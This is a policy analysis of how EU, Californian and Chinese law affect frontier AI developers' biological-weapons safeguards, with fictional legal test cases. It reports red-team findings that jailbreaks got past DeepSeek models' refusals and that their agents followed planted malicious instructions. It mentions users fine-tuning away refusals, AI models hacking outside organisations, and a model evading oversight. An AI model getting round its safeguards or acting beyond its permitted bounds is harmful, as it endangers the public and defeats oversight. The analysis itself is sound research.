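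The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". In these dialogues, the Office's staff and a provider discuss the provider's methods. The Office will use its formal powers where dialogue is insufficient. Several groups want the Office to move faster. Uuk reports that the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, together with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, have asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers report about their own models.

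Christoph argues for early action by comparing the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law's main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X. The Commission imposed no fines in the first year, but by his account, platforms that had treated compliance as a formality changed their approach when they saw it asking questions and publishing findings. AI developers are watching the Commission in the same way. If it does not follow up on the August requests, an engineer who wants to delay a release for another month of biology tests will find it harder to convince the sales department.

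The Office's experience in the autumn also counts against relying on dialogue. It had been talking to OpenAI and Anthropic for months but still learned of some incidents from newspapers. The companies were not necessarily hiding these incidents, since they may not have known about them either, but a regulator that depends on what companies tell it cannot learn about incidents they have missed.

Dialogue still has advantages. Both companies briefed the Commission before they went public, and they might have been slower to do so if every admission led directly to a fine. The duty is also hard to punish quickly, because Article 55 does not specify how much help with a weapon is too much, and the Commission would have to prove that a provider had breached it intentionally or negligently. If the Court of Justice threw out the first case because the standard was too vague, developers would feel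 less at risk of a fine than they do now.

Staffing is the more immediate limit. According to Virkkunen's parliamentary answer, the AI Office has more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of whom have a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. That helps with hacking, but it is unclear how many of them understand virology. Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people as enforcement began. Christoph reports that Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission is also still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

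Outside experts can fill part of the gap, but there are few of them, and many work with the companies they would be judging. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. SecureBio might therefore have trouble qualifying to evaluate GPT-6.2 Astra, although few organisations know that model better.

The Commission also faces pressure from the American government. Help Net Security wrote in August that the new powers could worsen an already tense relationship between the Commission and American AI companies. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business, President Trump threatened a trade investigation. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X. That month the US government barred Thierry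 Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. The pressure has not stopped the Commission, which imposed €890 million in penalties on Google under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, etailment reports.

A withdrawal order against a leading AI model would be harder to defend in Europe than a fine on Google, because European companies that had built products on the model would lose it too. Uuk says the Commission also hopes to persuade the United States to join a global agreement on AI after the midterm elections, and an early fine could spoil that effort. But fear of an immediate trade dispute is a weak reason not to open a case. The X case took two years from the opening of proceedings to the fine, and at that pace a case opened in early 2027 would end in 2029, under a different US president.

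An evaluation would be a better next step than a fine. The Office apparently needs one before it can request mitigation measures against a systemic risk, and it can start one without accusing anyone of a breach. Evaluators could test how much one widely used model helps with a known pathogen, with and without its safeguards, and discuss the results with the provider while there was still time to improve the safeguards. The provider would have to cooperate or risk a fine for refusing access, and a refusal is much easier to prove than inadequate mitigation. Article 92 does not require the Commission to announce the evaluation or publish a summary, so other developers would learn from it only if the Commission chose to do both.

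## Whether developers behave differently where the law binds

A law can change what companies do before anyone enforces it, so the absence of fines doesn't prove that the new rules have had no effect. Nor does the presence of safeguards prove that the rules have worked, since developers may have adopted them for other reasons. Even where the law requires a developer to deal with biological misuse, crediting the law for a classifier implies that the developer would otherwise have left it out, built a weaker one or switched it off sooner. If a safeguard predates the legal requirement, the requirement didn't cause the developer to adopt it, but may still keep the developer from neglecting it later.

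### Which came first

Three leading American developers applied their first strong CBRN safeguards within about ten weeks of each other in 2025. Anthropic (2026) says it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of classifiers, access controls and security measures, in May. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to trigger the package, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as having "High" capability in biology, and Google on 1 August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Each developer applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule out that its model was dangerous enough to need them, though none had established that it was.

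| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | China's Interim Measures on generative AI take effect | Law |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first safety framework | Company decision |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its framework | Company decision |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework | Company decision |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force, with most duties to follow later | Law |
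| May 2025 | Anthropic activates ASL-3 | Company decision |
| July 2025 | OpenAI applies its "High" safeguards for biology | Company decision |
| 1 August 2025 | Google applies CBRN safeguards to Deep Think | Company decision |
| 2 August 2025 | Article 55 of the AI Act begins to apply to new models | Law |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 begins to apply | Law |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce Article 55 | Law |

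All three companies introduced their safeguards before Article 55 applied, Google only one day before, and their models also qualified for the EU's extension for models already on the market. SB 53 was still a bill, and the companies did not offer these products to the public in mainland China. So no legal duty in force at the time can explain why they introduced the safeguards.

The coming duty might explain part of this. The AI Act had been law for a year, and experts spent the spring of 2025 drafting the Code of Practice using comments from developers. A classifier takes months to build and connect to a company's products. An engineer who knows that a rule will apply in August has good reason to start in January, so the order of dates alone cannot show whether a developer was preparing for the EU rule or acting for other reasons.

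Companies also influenced the legislators. Anthropic writes that voluntary frameworks helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise describes the frameworks as a source for legislation. If legislators copy what leading companies already do, those companies' practice will match the law even where the law has not changed it. The law may still affect companies that were doing less, or keep the leaders from weakening their practices.

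The most direct evidence of what causes developers' behavior comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped to devise this kind of policy in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on it. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without something very much like its voluntary policy. Researchers gave priority to the protective classifiers largely because the policy created a deadline. Many other departments then had to help, for instance by integrating the classifiers into products, handling complaints about false alarms and getting partners who resell the models to run the same protections. Karnofsky thinks that without a written company goal, some teams would not have cooperated and the protection would have been weak.

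He has an obvious interest in his own project's success, but he also admits he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and he describes a mechanism that former colleagues could dispute. His account suggests that a promise can lead a company to adopt a safeguard even when no law requires it, at least while the company finds the burden bearable.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy originally tied each set of protections to a level of capability. If a model reached a level before the matching protections were ready, the company was to stop training or delay release. Such promises were still common in December 2025, when *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve companies' policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

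On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the pledge. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. The company's own plans include its existing chemical and biological safeguards. Anthropic promises to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, and to continue vetting exempted users, red-teaming and rewarding people who report jailbreaks. For models that could help expert teams create novel weapons, it promises equally strong protections over a wider range of uses.

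The more demanding measures became recommendations. They include protecting the weights to roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels, and making a strong case that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get past the safeguards. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation. They suspect Anthropic no longer considers these risks likely to cause a catastrophe.

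#### The company's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. According to Futurism, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

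Anthropic also found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Some of the protections it expected to need at higher levels were also more than any single company could provide. RAND considers its fifth security level currently impossible to reach and thinks that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

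Williams and Freund add that under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly protections or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to make that finding. Karnofsky reports that risk assessments did come under distorting pressure as the next level approached. A statute with the same structure would create the same incentive, unless someone outside the company decided whether the model had crossed the threshold.

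#### The critics' reply

The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and so made future agreements between laboratories and governments harder. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, writes in a comment there on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would stop the company from abandoning its commitments when they became inconvenient. Another commenter writes that people had made career decisions based on that understanding.

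Karnofsky replies that the company could always revise the policy and had always reserved the right to relax it if competitors did not keep up. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression of a firmer commitment. Williams and Freund write that in 2023 this right applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it applied if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The 2026 policy goes further, because Anthropic now starts from the lower level of protection and adds the stronger measures only if others adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

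The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that a company should still answer for a broken promise. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first, but came to prefer an honest retreat to a pledge the company would not have kept. Nobody in the debate disputes that Anthropic's leaders alone could decide whether to keep the pledge, which they dropped before any model had tested it.

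#### What the law did in this episode

SB 53 had applied for eight weeks when Anthropic changed its policy, and Article 55 for more than six months. Neither law had required a pledge to pause, and neither prevented the change. Anthropic also describes its legal compliance in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as OpenAI does in its Frontier Governance Framework. A company that divides its promises this way can weaken the voluntary ones without changing those a prosecutor could enforce. Google DeepMind appears to have kept a single framework, which *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* tentatively welcomes.

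Anthropic kept its weapons classifiers in the revision. The law may be one reason, since classifiers are the protection a regulator would most readily expect under Article 55. But they were also already running, and Anthropic describes their cost as reasonable. The company gave up commitments it expected to be expensive and kept the ones it could afford, which it might have done under any legal system.

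Later events complicate the critics' prediction that Anthropic would never stop for safety's sake. In April the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic 2026, list of changes). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan 2026) reports that by September the company had paused some training after its models hacked outside organisations. thezvi had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. A partial pause may not meet that standard, but Anthropic had not specifically promised to pause.

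Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to lower their own commitments. In April 2026 Google mostly strengthened its commitments, adding an earlier warning level for CBRN risk and stricter security against insiders. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company consider what rivals do when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models are already available with few protections, so a careless developer can lower the standard for more careful ones.

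This dependence on rivals is the best argument that binding law would change behaviour. In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic commits that, if it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make a strong case for safety, it will match their protections and delay its models until it can. A law requiring every leading developer to make such a case would help to meet that condition. This prediction can be tested only after a legislature passes a law much stricter than SB 53.

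### How many promises companies keep

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored how well sixteen companies had kept eight commitments made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, including testing for CBRN and cyber risks and protecting model weights. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, taken word for word from the text, and gave each company a one or a zero on each, using only what the company had published itself by the end of 2024.

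The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had less time because it signed only in July 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, took the top six places. Companies scored lowest on weight security, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero on it, so the other five averaged only a little over 50%.

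Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found too little public evidence, so a zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much companies disclose than of how secure they are. But a promise that outsiders cannot check gives them little assurance, even if the company is keeping it.

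Companies also report on themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its own policy in the first year. For example, one round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company judged that none of this had made its models less safe, and then relaxed several of the rules concerned, extending the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, days before it activated ASL-3, it also excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It explained that a jailbreak available to many users was a more likely route to a weapon than theft by one of a few employees. That may be correct, but the timing shows how easily a company can change a voluntary standard shortly before it has to meet it.

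*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assesses twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores reflect what the companies commit to do, and their actual safeguards could be weaker or stronger. The assessment still matters for laws such as SB 53, because they hold companies to their own plans.

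None of these results isolates the effect of law. But Wang and colleagues' evidence ends in 2024, before Article 55 and SB 53 applied, so it can serve as a baseline. Someone could score the same companies on the same 30 indicators in 2027. A large rise in scores among developers the laws cover, without a similar rise among the others, would suggest the laws had at least made companies disclose more.

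### Tests of DeepSeek's safeguards

The available tests suggest that American chatbots had stronger weapons safeguards than Chinese ones in 2025, even though only China then required developers to file a safety assessment before public release. If legal duties were the main cause of these safeguards, the Chinese chatbots should have had the stronger ones.

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST. TechRepublic gives ranges of 95 to 100% and 5 to 12%, which may cover a different set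 of requests. In CAISI's tests, agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider.

The examples TechRepublic gives are phishing and malware, so the result is better evidence about cyber misuse than about CBRN weapons. A model may also respond to a malicious request with instructions that do not work. CAISI has an interest in the result too. Its report described Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). That does not make the numbers wrong, and the gap is too wide for small choices of method to explain, but a replication outside the American government would be more convincing.

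The research organisation FAR.AI tested a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on requests about CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* reports that the model refused every plain request. But testers imitating attackers with little skill got past the safeguards in 98 to 100% of attempts, and a weakness known from the previous model was still there.

These figures fit the weakness in China's filing standard, which does not require companies to test refusals with disguised questions. A developer that trained its model only to meet the standard could produce the pattern that FAR.AI found. We can only guess whether DeepSeek did this, but the result shows that a model can refuse every harmful request that is plainly worded and still have almost no resistance to attack.

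Weak safeguards matter more as models improve. In April 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the leading American ones, according to NIST. Around August 2025, eight months earlier, American developers had concluded that they could no longer rule out their models giving novices serious help with weapons. This suggests that DeepSeek's developers face the same question, though the comparison is rough because CAISI measured general ability in cybersecurity, software, natural sciences, reasoning and mathematics, not help with weapons.

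### Filed services and downloaded weights

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, so its DeepSeek results describe the model without the filters that a company may add to its own service. (TechRepublic says CAISI tested every model this way, but this can hardly be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish.) A service that has passed filing in China should have such filters, and they probably stop at least some weapons requests.

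Neither test shows how many they stop. FAR.AI notes that anyone with access to DeepSeek's programming interface could exploit the weakness it found, not only people who download the weights. But an interface for foreign developers may have different filters from the chatbot in mainland China, which is the service the filing covers.

In a fair comparison, testers would put the same weapons questions, plain and disguised, to the filed service and to the downloaded weights of the same version, and experts would judge the seriousness of the answers without knowing where they came from. The testers should also ask politically sensitive questions. CAISI already measures political alignment, as in its evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, published by NIST. Since the filing standard concentrates on political content, a company that builds its filters to satisfy the regulator should show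 a larger gap between service and weights on politics than on weapons. If the gap were equally large on both, the cause would probably be something other than the wording of the standard, such as a general filter or informal pressure from officials.

### Separating law from reputation, lawsuits and customers

A developer with no legal duty may still install a biology classifier because it fears a scandal, a lawsuit or the loss of a large customer. These pressures often favour the same safeguard, and a company rarely has to say which one led it to act. However, they should have the most effect in different places and at different times.

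Concern for reputation influences developers most where outsiders can see what they do. A journalist can test how a chatbot answers questions about nerve agents, but cannot inspect a data centre or the version of the model that only employees use. If the law has a separate effect, it should therefore be clearest in weight security and internal safeguards, where public pressure is weak and an authority can demand documents. Developers scored low on weight security in 2024, so they have plenty of room to improve.

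A company that worries mainly about negligence claims should respond more to court rulings than to new statutes. It would improve its records and safeguards after a judge allowed such a claim to proceed, including in states without a frontier-safety law. Insurers might also begin to ask about red-teaming before selling a policy. If developers changed their behavior after SB 53 took effect, with no new court ruling or insurance condition, that would be better evidence that the statute caused the change.

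Customers may want more restrictions or fewer. A bank may want proof that a model will not help hackers, while a vaccine laboratory wants fewer refusals. Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology blocks in August 2026, the same month the Commission gained the power to fine it. Even if the company removed only false alarms, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers add restrictions in every area as enforcement approaches.

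The effect of enforcement is hard to measure in August 2026. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July gave any company a reason to tighten its controls, regardless of Article 101.

Comparing safeguards across places and companies would give better evidence of the law's effect. If a developer ran a stronger classifier for users in the EU than for users elsewhere, the law would be the obvious explanation. Identical safeguards everywhere would prove less, because one worldwide system is often cheaper to run than two. Researchers could also compare developers just above and just below SB 53's revenue threshold. Companies of nearly the same size have similar customers and similar reputations to protect, but only those above the threshold must publish and follow a framework. However, very few developers of the models SB 53 covers are anywhere near the threshold.

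The clearest test of whether a law changes developers' behavior would come if it disappeared, for instance if Congress overrode California's SB 53 before federal duties replaced it. Developers that also sell in Europe would still have to satisfy Article 55, so the most informative companies would be those that don't sell there. If they kept their classifiers on and didn't cut their security budgets, SB 53 was probably not the reason they had maintained these safeguards.

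## Four test cases under the three legal systems

The four cases are fictional, and the answers are the author's analysis of the legal texts, not decisions of any court or authority. The EU answers rely heavily on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. In September 2026, the law firm Slaughter and May wrote that many of the issues most important to model providers "remain unclear".

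### A developer switches off its biology filter after release

An American developer with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it in the EU and California in March 2026. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice and promised in its published framework that every public version will have a classifier that blocks dangerous biology requests. In September, after complaints about false alarms, the developer switches the classifier off without telling anyone.

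Before release, the developer had to notify the European Commission that the model would cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. According to the Commission, a developer should estimate the total before the main training run starts. The notification gives the amount of computation to two significant figures and explains the estimate, but it does not have to mention biology. As a signatory, the developer also had to prepare a model report on the risks and safeguards.

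California required the developer to publish a framework and, by the day of release, a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows a system card to serve as this report. The developer may black out passages to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the AI Act, under which companies make similar disclosures directly to regulators. Neither system required the developer to get permission to release the model.

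The AI Act has no article on switching off a safeguard, so the answer depends on when the duty to mitigate ends. Under the guidelines, the provider must assess and mitigate systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle, which starts with the main training run and continues through its sale and use. The European Commission expects more thorough measures "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model", and removing the main protection against biological misuse is surely such a decision. The developer could still argue that its refusal training is enough, since Article 55 does not require a classifier. It would then need results from testing the model without the classifier, which it may not have if it switched the classifier off because of customer complaints.

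Changes by the original provider, however large, do not create a new model. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier draft had left this possible. The final rule usually helps the regulator, because a developer cannot escape its earlier duties by calling an update a new product. But it can also help providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. They have until August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines apply that extension to the model's whole lifecycle. If the developer had released its model in July 2025, it could apparently have retrained it, sold the improved version and switched off the classifier in 2026 without yet breaching Article 55. It is unclear how far the Commission would let a company rely on the extension in this way.

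In California, the developer has broken its own framework, which is a violation whether or not the model has changed. It is less clear whether the developer also had to publish a new report in September. SB 53 requires one for a "substantially modified version" of a model, but leaves the developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. The company could argue that the model is unchanged, because the classifier is a separate program and the statute defines a frontier model by its training. That argument would be much weaker if the company had instead retrained the model to stop refusing biology questions. The March report might also have become misleading, since it describes a classifier that no longer runs, though the company would reply that the report was true when it was published.

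The Commission could demand information, evaluate the model and, if the evaluation raised serious concern, ask the developer to restore the classifier. It could also ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. California's attorney general could sue for a civil penalty, but it is uncertain whether a judge would also order the developer to turn the classifier back on. At the federal level, only the FTC has obvious grounds to act, and only if the company kept advertising the protection.

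### A Chinese developer publishes the weights of a filed model

A company in Hangzhou trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations. It files a chat service with the CAC, launches it in China and then uploads the model's weights to a public repository, where anyone in the world can download them under a free licence.

The company had to complete a safety assessment and wait for the CAC to accept its filing for the chat service, but it apparently had to submit nothing for the weights. The national standard behind the filing, as translated by CSET, defines the service as content generation for the public and describes providers as offering it through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." An official could make only a weak argument that the "etc." covers a download, because the company generates nothing for someone who runs the file on their own computer. The CAC still has leverage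 over the company because it can suspend the chat service in China, but no published rule specifies what the company would have to do to the weights to avoid that.

The same upload has much heavier consequences in the EU. The European Commission counts a first upload to a public repository, for direct download in the EU, as placing the model on the market. The provider is the company that developed the model, not the one that hosts the file. Because the model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, its free licence does not exempt the company. Before the upload, the company should have notified the Commission, appointed a representative in the EU and mitigated the risk of weapons misuse.

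The company might try to avoid all this by excluding Europe. The guidelines accept an exclusion that is "clear and unequivocal", but they discuss it for a developer that supplies a model outside the EU to another business. If a French firm ignored the exclusion and built a chatbot for European customers on the model, the firm would count as the provider and be responsible for the biological risks of a model it did not train. The guidelines do not address a private person in Lyon who downloads the weights without building anything on them. It is also uncertain whether one sentence in a licence is enough if people throughout Europe can still download the model.

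The Commission lets an open-source licence forbid uses that would significantly endanger public safety, if the restriction is proportionate. A careful company will include such a term, but licence terms are a poor safeguard because someone who wants to make a nerve agent will ignore them.

The most difficult issue is who is responsible for a modified copy. Suppose a user retrains the model to stop refusing and uploads the result. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines set a rough threshold of more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. In this case that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the user is probably not a provider. However,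 the threshold is only indicative, and removing the safeguards arguably does change systemic risk significantly. The Commission has not ruled out this reading, but enforcing it against anonymous users would be hopeless.

The Commission's reason for its threshold suggests that the original developer remains responsible for the effects of small changes. The Commission holds those who make large changes responsible because the first provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such changes will alter the risk. This implies that the first provider can foresee the effects of small changes, and developers know that users strip refusals from open models. The Hangzhou company should therefore have assessed how the model would behave without refusals. This conclusion is inferred from the guidelines, not stated in them, but it fits Article 55 better than leaving nobody responsible.

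If the company did not do this, the Commission could fine it and ask it to withdraw the model. Neither measure would retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, and a fine is hard to collect from a company with no offices, customers or assets in Europe.

SB 53 would not apply, because the model is below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. If the model were above the threshold and the company had more than $500 million in revenue, the statute's wording would cover it, because the definition of a frontier developer does not require a presence in California and "deploy" includes making a model available for copying and modification. It is uncertain whether the state could enforce the law against a company with no business there. No AI law gives the federal government power to stop the upload, although CAISI can download the weights and test them without permission.

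### A small company releases a specialised biology model

A developer with twelve staff and €3 million in annual revenue trains a model on genetic sequences, using 10^22 operations. The model proposes changes to viral proteins, which is useful for vaccine design but could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. The developer releases it for download in all three jurisdictions.

The company's training run was far below every threshold. It used a tenth of the computation at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, a thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a ten-thousandth of California's. More computation would not necessarily change the result in the EU. The Commission lists a model that transcribes speech and one that models weather or physical systems as outside the rules, despite each being trained with 10^24 operations, because they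 can do only a narrow set of tasks. A program that designs proteins closely resembles these models.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, but only if the model is general-purpose. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. Designation therefore could not have made this company test anything before release, and the weights would have spread by the time the Commission acted.

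The answer is less obvious if the company starts from someone else's general model. Suppose it fine-tunes an open model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. Its own 10^22 operations are about 0.03% of the original computation, far below the third that would normally make it a provider. It could also train a small model on a large one's answers. The guidelines do not require it to count the computation used to train the large model, though it must count what it used to generate private training data. In both cases, a capable specialist model can reach the public without any provider having to assess it under Article 55. The maker of the original open model still has its own duty, but can hardly test for every later specialisation.

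California's SB 53 excludes the company for two independent reasons. The company has used too little computing power, and the law covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". For now, the state encourages but does not require developers to report critical incidents with smaller general models. That encouragement does not cover specialised models.

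The company's size does not exempt it in China, but the filing duty probably does not cover a tool that outputs protein sequences. It is more likely to cover a chatbot for biology students. According to CSET, the standard allows a specialised model not to answer test questions on general subjects outside its field, such as Chinese history or customs, but the company must then add those subjects to the questions that the model should refuse. If the company used this exemption, the biology chatbot would have to refuse a question about a festival, although no entry in the standard specifically requires it to refuse one about enhancing a virus.

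No AI regulator in the three jurisdictions clearly had the power to stop this release, and the company did not have to submit or publish anything about weapons beforehand. The company's best defence is that such a model mostly helps people who already have a laboratory and years of training, so it adds fewer possible attackers than a chatbot that coaches beginners. But for a skilled attacker, this may be the most useful of the four models. A law could cover specialised models if it relied on capability tests instead of measures of computation, but many small and harmless research groups would then have to run the tests too.

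### A developer keeps a dangerous model for its own staff

A large Californian developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. Tests show that it can guide a beginner through producing a known pathogen, and the company decides not to sell it. Its engineers in San Francisco and Dublin use it every day, mainly to write code and design the next model.

California deals with this case most directly. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also cover how the company reviews safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". Since nobody outside receives the model, the company does not have to publish a report on it. It must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it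 chooses. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed this requirement and made the summaries confidential.

The Office can read that the model is dangerous but has no express power under SB 53 to stop the engineers using it. The attorney general could act if the company broke its framework or lied about it. Another weakness is that SB 53 counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. However dangerous the model, the company would not have to report the theft under that heading until somebody was hurt. By contrast, for models covered by the AI Act, the European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights, among the incidents that providers must report.

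It is disputed whether the AI Act covers this model. Pistillo (2025) calls it an open question and sets out the arguments on both sides in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the research organisation Apollo Research.

The company would begin with the Act's wording. Article 2 applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market. It also covers "putting into service", which includes a provider's own use in the EU, but only for AI systems (a model together with the software that makes it usable). The company has never placed its model on a market and can also invoke the exclusion for research and prototyping before release.

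Pistillo answers with recital 97, under which a provider's model counts as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Engineers usually work through a coding assistant or an agent built around the weights rather than with the bare weights, so the Dublin office has arguably put such a system into service. The opposite reading would also be perverse, because the Act would then cover weak systems that a company uses internally but not the strongest ones.

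Recital 97 can be read both ways. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one sentence contains the exemption for purely internal processes, and the next adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Commission's guidelines repeat the substance of the exemption in their list of examples but omit the word "always". A recital can also only help to interpret an article. Pistillo relies on that limit when a different recital seems to widen the exception for research, and the company could make the same argument against his use of recital 97.

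The company's other defence is that its engineers are doing research. Article 2(6) exempts a model only if the company both built and uses it for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that also writes ordinary code and emails has more than one purpose. Pistillo compares the exception with the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which separates scientific research from research that develops a product or scales up its production. Under REACH, scientific research is carried out under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. A whole company using a model every day to build its next commercial model looks more like product development. The AI Act exempts product development only until the company puts the model or system into service.

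The Act probably covers the model once the Dublin engineers use it for everyday work, but a court could reasonably decide otherwise. If the company used the model only in San Francisco, the case for coverage would be much weaker, because the phrase "own use in the Union" would no longer describe that use. If the company later sold the model in Europe, its duties would extend back over the period of internal use. Such periods can be long. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

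The Commission's remedies also fit this case badly. It can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, but these measures would have little effect on a model that was never for sale. A request for tighter access controls after an evaluation would be more useful. But the Commission would first have to know that the model existed, and a company that believes it is outside the Act will not have notified anyone.

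In China, a developer in the same position would not need to file, and no US federal statute requires the Californian company to report or protect the model. Even where a law covers internal use, it can be hard to tell when a duty applies again after a change. Kwon and Casper (2026) point to this uncertainty in their study of how internal systems can escape regulation, and it matters for a model that engineers may retrain every week.

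### The six questions answered

The table gives the position in early December 2026 and leaves out bills that have not passed.

| | Is there a duty? | Does the text set out what to do? | Must anyone approve or receive an assessment before release? | Who is covered? | What is the penalty? | Is it likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, to assess and mitigate systemic risk | Only in general terms; the detail is in a voluntary Code | No approval; the Commission receives a notification, and signatories prepare a model report | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations or designated by the Commission; internal use uncertain | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall | Uncertain; only information requests so far |
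| US federal level | No | Only in voluntary guidance | No; testing is by agreement | Nobody, except companies that make deceptive claims or use unfair practices | Usually an order first, and fines for breaking it | Uncertain; an FTC inquiry is open |
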